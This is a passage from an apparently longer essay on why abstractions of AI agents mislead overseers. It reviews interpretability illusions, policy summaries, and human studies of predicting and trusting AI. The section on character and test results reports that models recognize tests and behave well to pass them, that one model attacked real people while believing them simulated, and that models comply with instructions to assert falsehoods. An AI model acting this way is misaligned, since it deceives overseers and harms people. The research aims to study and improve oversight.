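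Now suppose that the original warehouse never had a wet floor and the robot moves to a new one where every floor is wet. The old error is 0.01 and the distance is 1, so the bound is 1.01. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. If only half of the floors in the new warehouse are wet, the bound is 0.51, and the summary could still be wrong on every wet floor. The bound depends on how often new situations come up, not on how often the summary is wrong in them. The same problem arises in CoinRun levels with the coin in an unfamiliar place, because no number of ordinary levels would have shown how the agent behaves there.

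The distance is also hard to measure. If each exact state counts as a separate situation, almost every state of a complicated agent is new, and the distance is close to 1 even on an ordinary day. To get a useful figure, someone has to group the states by a few features. If those features include the floor, the distance in the example is 0.48. If they include only the aisle and the type of obstacle, the distance may well be zero, and the bound would put the error at no more than 2.2% when it is really 30.5%. This happens because the calculation assumes that the abstraction's error within each category stays the same, but the floor changes that error without changing the category. Choosing the right categories requires knowing what matters to the agent, which is what the abstraction was supposed to show.

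### Simplified networks that match only on easy or familiar input

The robot's figures are invented, but researchers can measure the same effect when the abstraction is a program that runs alongside the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. To understand a network, researchers often simplify its internal numbers until a pattern becomes visible, then treat the pattern as an account of how the network works. Friedman and colleagues ran the simplified networks and checked whether they gave the same answers as the originals.

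#### The bracket task

Their main task uses a *Dyck language*, which consists of strings of correctly balanced brackets, such as "([])[]". The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, so this example has a maximum depth of two. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so a network that predicts the closing bracket has to find that opening bracket, however far back it is. Friedman and colleagues scored predictions only for closing brackets at least ten positions away from their opening brackets.

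They trained the networks on 200,000 sentences with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. They then made test sets of 20,000 sentences each:

- **Seen structures:** patterns of opening and closing that occurred in training, with different types of bracket.
- **Unseen structures:** patterns that did not occur in training, split into sentences of up to 32 brackets and longer ones.
- **Unseen depth:** sentences from a version of the language that allows a depth of up to 20.

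The original networks were perfect or nearly so on new sentences within the training depth, and about 75% accurate on the deeper ones.

Each network had two layers, and its method was fairly easy to identify. In a transformer, each position produces a *query*, a list of numbers that works like a search term, and a *key*, which works like a label. The network gives most attention to the positions whose keys best match the query. The first layer appeared to compute the depth at each position, and the second used the depth to find the most recent open bracket. This method closely resembles an algorithm other researchers had written by hand for the same task.

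#### Three simplifications

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- **Singular value decomposition (SVD):** This technique finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences, kept the first few directions and discarded the rest.
- **Clustering:** They sorted the same keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the center of its nearest cluster.
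- **One-hot attention:** They gave all the attention to the best-matching position and none to any other. This requires no data.

On seen structures, the SVD version needed only four of the original 32 dimensions to match the full network's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On unseen structures, the full network remained almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version's predictions differed considerably from the network's. Clustering produced a similar gap between seen and unseen structures. Someone who had checked either simplification only on seen structures would have concluded that it captured the network's method, and would then have wrongly predicted that the network would fail on some unseen structures.

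One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It closely matched the original network on every test set except the deeper sentences, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. On those sentences, the original sometimes gave the most attention to the correct bracket but still answered wrongly because it spread too much of the rest over other brackets. One-hot attention avoids this mistake because it puts all the attention on one bracket.

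An overseer therefore can't correct for unfamiliar conditions by assuming that an abstraction always underestimates or always overestimates what the agent can do. The overestimate in this experiment was small and came from one simplification on one test set. But that simplification had the best record, and its success on unseen structures did not guarantee success at greater depths.

#### What the simplifications missed

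Friedman and colleagues compared the errors of the original model with those of a version reduced to eight dimensions to find out what the simplification had lost. At depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, the original often succeeded where the simplified version failed. At shallower depths, both made similar mistakes and attended to brackets two levels too high or too low. The simplified version could explain some of the original's errors in familiar cases, but not its errors at greater depth.

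Mistakes of two levels occur because the network's keys and queries encode whether a depth is odd or even more strongly than they encode the exact depth. A simplification that keeps only the strongest patterns will preserve the difference between odd and even depths but blur the exact depth. Plots of the deeper sentences also suggest that the network may use extra directions to tell great depths apart. In a sample with no deep sentences, the keys and queries would vary little along these directions, so SVD would discard them.

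Friedman and colleagues expect that adding unusual cases to the sample would sometimes help. It may not be enough, since a network can represent a feature faintly even when the feature is in the data and matters for new cases. They point to a similar episode in neuroscience, where researchers long studied the retina with simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, and nobody could have discovered this with bars and grids alone.

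#### How far the result goes

The sentences with seen structures were easier as well as more familiar, since none was longer than 30 brackets, much shorter than typical training sentences. Friedman and colleagues also tested a fresh random sample from the training distribution, and the results were nearly identical to those for long sentences with unseen structures. Almost every random sentence has a new structure, because even 30 brackets can form more than nine million structures. Part of the gap is therefore a failure on typical new sentences, and only the deeper sentences are clearly out-of-distribution. In one respect this is more worrying, because an abstraction that passes a test on easy cases can still fail on ordinary ones.

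In a more practical test, Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers to predict the next character in about 200,000 functions of Java code, with brackets nested at most three deep. They simplified one *attention head* at a time (each network had 16 of these matching mechanisms) and tested the result on new Java functions, more deeply nested Java functions, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

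The simplified model agreed with the original consistently more often on Java than on the other languages, a statistically significant difference. This gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and common keywords. More deeply nested Java produced no discernible gap. One possible explanation is that in code written by people, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so the network depends less on exact matching.

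The most sensitive head seemed to help the network find an earlier use of a name and copy it. With that head simplified, agreement with the original network on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other languages. These comparisons include only characters that the original predicted correctly, so every disagreement was an error by the simplified network. Where the original was wrong, agreement was lower overall, but the gap between languages was generally smaller.

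These networks are small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They think simplifying several together might produce larger gaps. Their simplifications are built from a network's internal numbers, while decision trees and text summaries are built from behavior, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the abstractions most overseers see. It does show that a simplification can match a network almost perfectly on one set of cases and still differ substantially on another, even when the network has only two layers and the task has exact rules.

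### Character and test results as abstractions

People often describe a language model by character traits, such as "honest" or "cautious," or by how it behaved in tests before release. When they call a model honest, they group together all the situations in which it could deceive someone and expect it to behave the same way in each.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the developer's tests of the model, includes results that don't fit that grouping. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it more often complied with instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. An overseer who knew only one of these findings could conclude that the model was more honest or less honest than its predecessors, and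 either conclusion would be wrong in some situations.

#### Training that works only in some contexts

Developers try to make such descriptions true by training a model to have a certain character. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of an Anthropic research team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. In tests that resemble those contexts, the model will show the intended character whether or not it does so elsewhere.

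There is encouraging evidence that training can improve behavior beyond its own examples. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the problems they targeted. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to simulated conversations over many turns, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the study chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and all of the new conditions were also tests.

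A model's own account of itself is no more reliable as an abstraction. During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on, against real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. An overseer who relied on those answers would have expected it not to attack. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

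#### When the model can recognize a test

Test results have a special weakness as abstractions because the model may be able to distinguish tests from real use. If it always could, the two sets of situations would not overlap, and the total variation distance between them would be 1. The error bound would then set no limit on bad behavior in real use, even if the model behaved well in every test. The model might still behave identically in both, but the tests could not establish that.

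In some cases, a model's recognition that it was being tested clearly affected its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well in alignment tests, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes this to the model recognizing the tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, the model showed misaligned behavior roughly 8% of the time, even though the subtraction only partly removed the effect of this recognition.

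Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of extreme scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model had shown many clear signs that it recognized the tests. The company wrote that it did not trust the results to represent behavior in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The problem has continued with newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for test awareness means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic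 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness reduces its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes behavior. Without one, an overseer can't use the 43% figure to correct the observed rate of misconduct. Suppose an audit found misconduct in 1% of transcripts, and awareness had prevented all misconduct in 43% of them. If those transcripts were otherwise like the rest, the rate without awareness would be 0.01 / 0.57, or about 1.8%, a modest increase. But they may differ from the rest, because a model is probably more likely to recognize an extreme or contrived scenario as a test, and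 extreme scenarios are where overseers most need a reliable prediction.

Recognizing a test may also have little effect on a model's behavior. Anthropic found in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects." The 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 should not be carried over to other models.

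Misconduct confined to certain contexts is also harder to rule out than misconduct that could appear anywhere, because testers have to find the right context first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to exist. For severe misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

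## How people extend an abstraction to situations it does not cover

When an abstraction doesn't cover a situation, an overseer still has to predict what the agent will do. The overseer can infer the agent's goal and work out how it would pursue that goal in the new situation, or recall similar situations and assume the agent will act as it did then. Programs can use both methods. Researchers call the first *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it works backward from behavior to reward, and the second *imitation learning*.

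### Two predictions for the same state

A CoinRun level can be reduced to a single row of nine squares, with the coin always on square 9, next to the end wall. An overseer sees the agent move right in three examples, from squares 3, 5 and 7. What will the agent do on square 5 if the coin is on square 2?

An overseer who copies past behavior can score each possible action $a$ by how closely the new state $s$ resembles the examples in which the agent took that action:

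$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} v(s, s_i)}{\sum_i v(s, s_i)}$$

Here $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the state and action in example $i$, and $v$ measures how similar two states are. All three examples are moves to the right, so "right" scores 1 however the overseer measures similarity. This kind of copying can never predict an action that is missing from the examples.

An overseer who infers a goal will probably decide that the agent wants the coin, and predict a move to the left. In the usual mathematical version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and each observed choice limits what the weights $w$ can be:

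$$w \cdot \big(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,a')}\big) \ge 0$$

The term $\mu^{(s,a)}$ is how much of each feature the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with less credit for later steps. The inequality means that the chosen action $a$ must be worth at least as much as any alternative $a'$. Suppose the features are "at the coin" and "at the end wall", each step of delay reduces their value by 10%, and the level ends when the agent reaches square 9. From square 5, moving right gets there in four steps, for 0.9⁴ = 0.656 of each feature. Moving left first takes six steps, for 0.531. The example therefore shows only that

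$$0.125\,(w_{\text{coin}} + w_{\text{wall}}) \ge 0$$

The other two examples also limit only the sum of the weights. If all the weight is on the coin, the agent should go left in the new level, and if it is all on the wall, the agent should go right.

For the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with the coin always at the end, copying the examples gives a better prediction than inferring a goal. Inferring a goal would probably work better for an agent whose training included coins in varied places, but the three examples look the same for both agents. The choice also depends on the form of the abstraction, because an overseer given a stated goal can do little but replan from it, while one given examples can either copy them or infer a goal. Replanning also requires the overseer to know what each action leads to, which is easy in a row of squares and hard in medicine.

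### What readers do with a set of examples

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested how much the reader's method matters. They worked with policy summaries, which are small sets of states paired with the agent's action in each. A program can choose the examples to suit a particular kind of reader:

$$\max_{T}\; \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k$$

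where $T$ is a set of $k$ examples, $M$ is the method the reader is assumed to use, $\hat{\pi}(T, M)$ is the policy such a reader would reconstruct, and $\rho$ measures how similar that is to the agent's actual policy $\pi^*$.

#### The simulations

The researchers built summaries for both methods in three simulated environments:

- **Gridworld:** a 9-by-9 grid with five types of square, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points.
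- **Pac-Man:** a 6-by-7 grid with one food pellet and one ghost.
- **HIV treatment:** a simulated patient with six blood measurements, for whom the agent prescribes either, both or neither of two drugs.

They then had programs reconstruct each policy by copying and by inferring a goal, and averaged the results over 75 runs. When each method used summaries built for it, copying predicted more actions correctly in the HIV and Pac-Man environments, while goal inference did so in the gridworld. Each method usually did much worse with a summary built for the other. The main exception was Pac-Man, where goal inference worked about equally well with either summary.

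#### The 147 participants

For the human study, Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into groups of 35 to 39. Each person saw one summary, containing either 24 states from the gridworld or 12 from the HIV environment. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that medical knowledge would not help. After a quiz and three practice predictions, participants predicted the agent's action in nine states that were not in the summary. The table compares their average accuracy with that of the programs on the same nine states.

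| Environment | Summary built for | Copying program | Goal-inferring program | People | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Copying | 67% | 33% | 45% | 25% |
| HIV | Goal inference | 33% | 78% | 33% | 25% |
| Gridworld | Copying | 78% | 22% | 38% | 20% |
| Gridworld | Goal inference | 11% | 100% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV environment, people answered about one more question out of nine correctly with the summary built for copying, a statistically significant difference. This fits what they later wrote about how they made their predictions. The researchers classified 78% as having compared the new patient with the examples, and only one person as having reasoned about what a treatment was for.

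The choice of test states probably exaggerates the benefit. Even with the summary built for goal inference, the copying program was right on 76% of all the HIV states outside the summary, but on only 33% of the nine states people were asked about. A broader set of questions might have shown a smaller difference between the two groups.

In the gridworld, the type of summary made no significant difference. 27% of participants described inferring a goal (one decided that the agent was always heading for a blue square), 15% described copying, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who inferred a goal averaged 66%, against 27% for those who copied. But these groups had only 20 and 11 people, and because participants chose their own strategies, those who inferred a goal may simply have been more careful throughout.

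Some participants also relied on the wrong features. They thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, despite instructions that only the color of the squares mattered. Whoever writes a summary therefore has to guess both how people will extend it and which features they will consider relevant. All nine test states came from the same environment as the summary, so these errors arose without any change in conditions.

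### Predicting where a language model will succeed

People also generalize when they decide what to use a language model for. Nobody can test it on every question, so they see a few answers and infer where else it will do well. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how these inferences can make a more capable model perform worse in use.

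#### A better model with worse results

An ordinary benchmark measures a model $f$ on a fixed mix of questions. If $p(x)$ is the share of question $x$ in that mix, and $t(x, f(x))$ is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\sum_x p(x)\, t(x, f(x))$$

In actual use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace $p(x)$ with $h(x \mid f)$, the share of use that people give to question $x$ when they have model $f$. The human-deployed performance is

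$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

Suppose one model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. A stronger one can also answer every question about multivariable calculus, but none about single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Users of the weaker model soon see its limits and ask it only about arithmetic, so all its answers are correct. Users of the stronger model conclude that it is good at mathematics in general and ask it about all three subjects. If they ask about each equally often, a third of its answers are wrong.

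Whether those users are worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With 100 questions per subject, the weaker model gives 100 correct answers, while the stronger one gives 200 correct and 100 wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $c$ points, the totals are 100 and $200 - 100c$. The stronger model is therefore the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct answer does good.

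#### The 18,972 judgments

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalize, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore used a program to select pairs that were more likely to change it, and collected 18,972 examples. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of the two questions whether an estimate would change. Its predictions scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so people generalize in fairly regular ways. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a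 wrong answer (46%) than after a correct one (32%).

People can be wrong when they use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. After seeing Llama-2 70B answer an economics question that required a calculation, respondents became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, but it got that question wrong. It also kept track of players who swapped positions in a soccer match, then failed an almost identically worded problem.

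#### When mistakes are costly

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' actual answers. For a belief $b$ that the model will be right, and an outcome $y$ of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, the score before scaling is

$$yb + \alpha(1 - y)(1 - b)$$

The first part rewards confidence in correct answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. A larger $\alpha$ gives the second part more weight and represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

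For a user who needs to be 50% sure, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569, and Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, had the worst, at 0.466. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, Alpaca had the best score, at 0.392, and GPT-4 had the worst, at 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The reversal is small, and it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The low scores of all eight models at the 99% threshold, each below 0.4, are more troubling than the order. At that threshold, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. A score below 0.4 therefore means that people would, on average, give the model a better than 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

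All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking should not be applied to current models. The underlying problem may persist in stronger models, because it depends on whether their remaining mistakes occur where people expect them. The survey also showed respondents only one earlier answer at a time, while a regular user sees many.

### Beliefs carried from one task to the next

Even with more evidence, people may apply a belief they formed about an AI on one task to other tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people in the United States three tasks with the same simulated AI assistant. It was scripted to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel, and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Task order varied between participants.

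Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either let the assistant answer or answered themselves, then saw the correct answer alongside the assistant's. They estimated the assistant's accuracy before the first round and after every round.

People carried part of their estimate of the assistant's accuracy from one task into the next. For every 10 points higher someone's final estimate was in one task, their first estimate in the next was about 3 points higher, or 4.3 points in a simpler analysis. By these figures, a person who ended one task believing the assistant was 80% accurate would begin the next with an estimate 12 to 17 points higher than a person who had ended at 40%.

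Biswas and colleagues treat a full reset as the rational response, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were dealing with the same assistant, and a system that does badly at one task may well do badly at another. Some carry-over is sensible when people know nothing else. The risk is greater if they are then slow to correct it, as participants in the experiment were.

The researchers compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require:

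$$\Delta b_t = \frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

where $f_t$ is 1 if the assistant was right in round $t$ and 0 if it was wrong, and $m_{t-1}$ is the belief that the rule gives before that round. The number $n_0$ represents how firmly a person held the initial belief, measured as a number of earlier observations. The researchers inferred it by asking participants how they would react to a correct or an incorrect answer. Someone who starts at 80% with $n_0 = 4$ and sees a wrong answer should drop by 0.8/5, or 16 points. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would be 8 points in this case.

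Participants acted on these beliefs and were more likely to hand a question to the assistant when they thought it was accurate. An overseer of a real agent would probably find such beliefs harder to correct. The participants saw the right answer within moments of every decision, but an overseer may get no clear sign of whether an early step in a long task was a mistake.

### How explaining a pattern can hide its exceptions

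An overseer who has seen an exception may still fail to learn it. Explaining something to oneself often improves understanding, but Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013) that it can hinder learning when a pattern has exceptions. They reasoned that a good explanation treats a case as an instance of something broader, so people looking for explanations will look for broad patterns and neglect individual cases.

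In the first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". One category was mostly for cold climates and the other for warm ones, as shown by features such as "drives on glaciers" or "made in Africa". Every vehicle also had a unique color, so participants could get a perfect score by memorizing them. Half of the participants saw vehicles that all fit the climate pattern, while the other half saw two that did not. After each answer, participants saw the correct category and either explained aloud why the vehicle might belong to it or said whatever they were thinking.

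When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of those who explained never sorted all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who only thought aloud. When the pattern always held, those who explained learned slightly faster, though the difference was not statistically significant. In both versions, those who explained learned more about the climate features and less about the colors.

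The second experiment used people in place of vehicles. The 164 participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted this either perfectly or with exceptions, while names and photographs always identified the person. Some participants explained each person's behavior as they studied, and others expected to explain it later. Explaining made no significant difference when the patterns were perfect, but led to more errors when they were not, especially on the exceptions. This gap appeared by the second of five rounds and remained in the last, although participants saw the correct answer every time.

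The closest case in AI oversight is when overseers have to explain an agent's actions themselves, for example in a review after each task. A reviewer who keeps explaining why the warehouse robot braked may become more attached to "stops for obstacles" and pay less attention to the times it didn't. This is plausible, but the experiments used short lists of features and categories, with no agent making decisions. They also tested explanations that people produced themselves, and reading one from a machine may have a different effect. Williams and colleagues add that ignoring exceptions can sometimes help, since a few odd cases in noisy data can distract learners from a real pattern. For an overseer, that benefit does not justify missing the exceptions when they are the dangerous cases.

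### How rare conditions drop out of memory

Even experienced users can extend an abstraction too far, because years of routine use can remove exceptions from their mental models. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, proposed this to explain gaps that earlier researchers had found in skilled pilots' knowledge of the Boeing 737's autopilot.

The autopilot has a number of modes, each of which does a job such as climbing or holding an altitude. To make the aircraft hold its current altitude, a pilot presses a switch. The full rule has two conditions:

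$$\text{switch pressed} \;\wedge\; \text{not following the glide slope} \;\rightarrow\; \text{hold altitude}$$

The glide slope is the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Pilots rarely want to level off while following it, so the second condition is almost always true when they press the switch. Javaux hypothesizes that a condition like this fades from memory and leaves a simpler rule, "press the switch to hold altitude". If air traffic control then asks for a level-off during the final approach, the switch does nothing, and pilots press it repeatedly. The correct procedure is to disconnect the autopilot, turn off both flight directors (on-screen steering guides), reconnect the autopilot and then press the switch.

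The simpler rule loses almost no fidelity in ordinary flying, just as the warehouse robot's summary lost little by leaving out wet floors while they were rare.

Javaux describes a second process, in which people extend a rule from familiar cases to others that look similar. In several climbing modes, the autopilot levels the aircraft off as it nears the chosen altitude. After an abandoned landing, it does so only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the climb began and the horizontal tail was at a suitable angle. Because both conditions usually hold and the maneuver is rare, some pilots expect the autopilot to level off as it does in other climbs, and may not notice if the aircraft climbs past the chosen altitude.

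The evidence for these two processes is preliminary. Javaux worked out 44 rules for four modes from manuals, interviews and simulator sessions, and relied on instructors' estimates of how often each condition came up. The information on pilots' errors came from earlier research, conversations with instructors and pilots at the airline Sabena, and informal observation in a simulator. The theory predicted some difficulties that instructors had not yet mentioned and later confirmed, but an explanation built around a list of known errors will always fit those errors fairly well. Javaux's later paper *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (2002) attributes users' knowledge of a system to implicit learning, or learning from experience without deliberate study.

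An autopilot is in some ways easier to oversee than an AI agent. Its rules are fixed and engineers know them, and pilots train regularly for rare events. Even so, Javaux found that the operations manual was sometimes incomplete or wrong, and pilots forgot conditions that instructors knew well. Nobody can write a complete manual for an agent whose policy is a neural network, and an update may change its behavior. Its overseers have to learn mostly from routine cases, which would rarely remind them of exceptions they once knew.

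## Whether abstractions raise confidence more than accuracy

An overseer who extends an abstraction too far may still catch the mistake if they feel unsure of the prediction. An abstraction is more dangerous when it makes people feel they understand an agent without helping them predict what it will do. Several research groups have run experiments relevant to this, using test cases from the same game or the same kind of question that the abstraction describes, which should favor the abstraction. Some found that confidence rose more than accuracy, others found that people understood the agent better, and a few didn't measure confidence.

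An abstraction can raise people's confidence more than their accuracy, which researchers can detect by comparing people who have the abstraction with people who don't. People can also be as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, in which case their confidence doesn't help an overseer decide which judgments to check. Most of these studies measured confidence on a five-point scale. Because a 4 out of 5 is not a probability, the results can show whether confidence and accuracy moved together, but not exactly how overconfident anyone was.

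### Approving rules that allow failure

Papers about temporal logic often claim that its formulas are easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited social science research in support, and none had asked anyone other than its own authors to interpret the formulas.

They then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each person judged 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. A specification in signal temporal logic, which can express time limits and numerical quantities, restricts the routes that blue may take. Participants had to decide whether every route that obeyed the specification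 would win. They could call the specification valid, invalid because no route could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed blue to lose.

For example, a specification might require a blue player to reach the flag within ten steps and return home within twenty. Many routes that obey it would win. But if it doesn't rule out the squares where red players stand, some routes that obey it would lose, so the correct answer is "invalid."

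Participants were right an average of 45% of the time (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward approval. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning route, when they needed to look for a losing one. Wrongly approving a specification is the worse error for an overseer, because it means approving a system that can fail.

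Confidence was almost no help in telling right judgments from wrong ones. People were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right, a gap the researchers call "operationally negligible." People familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between specifications presented as formulas, indented English text and decision trees, although participants preferred the English. Length and nesting made no significant difference to accuracy either, but all the specifications were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

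The task was new to all the participants, whereas real overseers would have some idea of how often specifications are valid. The specifications also restricted hypothetical plans rather than describing a learned agent. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment in which people trained in temporal logic judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those people did better, as expected with an easier question and only two possible answers, but they too had more trouble when the correct answer was no.

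### Recognizing an agent from its description

Researchers can run a more direct test with trained agents by choosing what each agent is rewarded for and asking people to identify it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the maze game Ms. Pac-Man. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make vulnerable, one for staying alive, and one for dying quickly.

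The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed them game screens, each with an explanation of an agent's decision. Participants chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would give 25%, and rated their confidence in each choice. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- **Similar-situation video:** a clip of what the agent did from a similar position during training.
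- **Reward forecast:** a chart and text giving the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps.
- **Next action:** a sentence stating the agent's next move.
- **Saliency map:** an image highlighting the parts of the screen that most influence the next move.

This gave 400 answers for each kind. The table groups "very unconfident" with "unconfident" and "very confident" with "confident," because few people chose the extremes.

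| Explanation | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when unconfident | Accuracy when neutral | Accuracy when confident | Share of answers given confidently | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-situation video | 53.0% | 38% | 49% | 57% | 68% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 35% | 33% | 37% | 45% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 33% | 29% | 28% | 55% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 18% | 25% | 24% | 47% | 3.23 |

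Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the videos. With the reward forecast, confident and unconfident answers were almost equally accurate. With the next-action sentence, confident answers were slightly less accurate than unconfident ones, and those marked "very confident" were right only 20.8% of the time. Each end of the confidence scale had only about 50 answers, so these differences are better read as no relationship than as a negative one. With the saliency maps, unconfident answers were less accurate than the rest, but even confident answers were no more accurate than guesses.

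More troublingly, participants felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. They rated the reward forecast lowest for understanding, yet it produced the second-highest accuracy. A developer who chose between these two by asking users which they understood better would pick the one that produced lower accuracy.

Even the forecast helped mainly with one goal. Only the agent that tried to die had negative rewards, so participants could recognize it from the minus sign, and they identified it 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance. The next-action sentence worked best for the agent that tried to survive, at 46.5%, but participants given that kind of explanation chose "survive" more often than any other goal, so part of this accuracy probably came from a tendency to pick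 that answer. Saliency maps misled participants, whose most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The researchers suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for a given goal differed from those the network relied on.

Participants answered only four questions per explanation, so individual scores are imprecise, and some participants reported being confused by the task or the explanations. The study also had no questions without an explanation. Each of the four explanations covers one decision or what is likely to follow it, rather than summarizing the whole policy, and viewers have to infer the goal themselves.

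Admoni and colleagues tested summaries of whole policies in a user study of their SySLLM method, in which a language model writes a text summary from a log. They compared these summaries with highlight videos, which show the moments when a wrong move would be worst for the agent. The analysis covered 192 people. In the first part, participants watched two minutes of an agent trying to unlock a door, then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on every measure, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behavior.

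In the second part, each participant received only one kind of summary. For each of three agents, they read or watched the summary and picked the matching agent from three videos of about 20 seconds each. Both groups did better than the 33% expected from guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. The groups were similarly confident about two of the agents. For the third, which could see only the squares near it, participants who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

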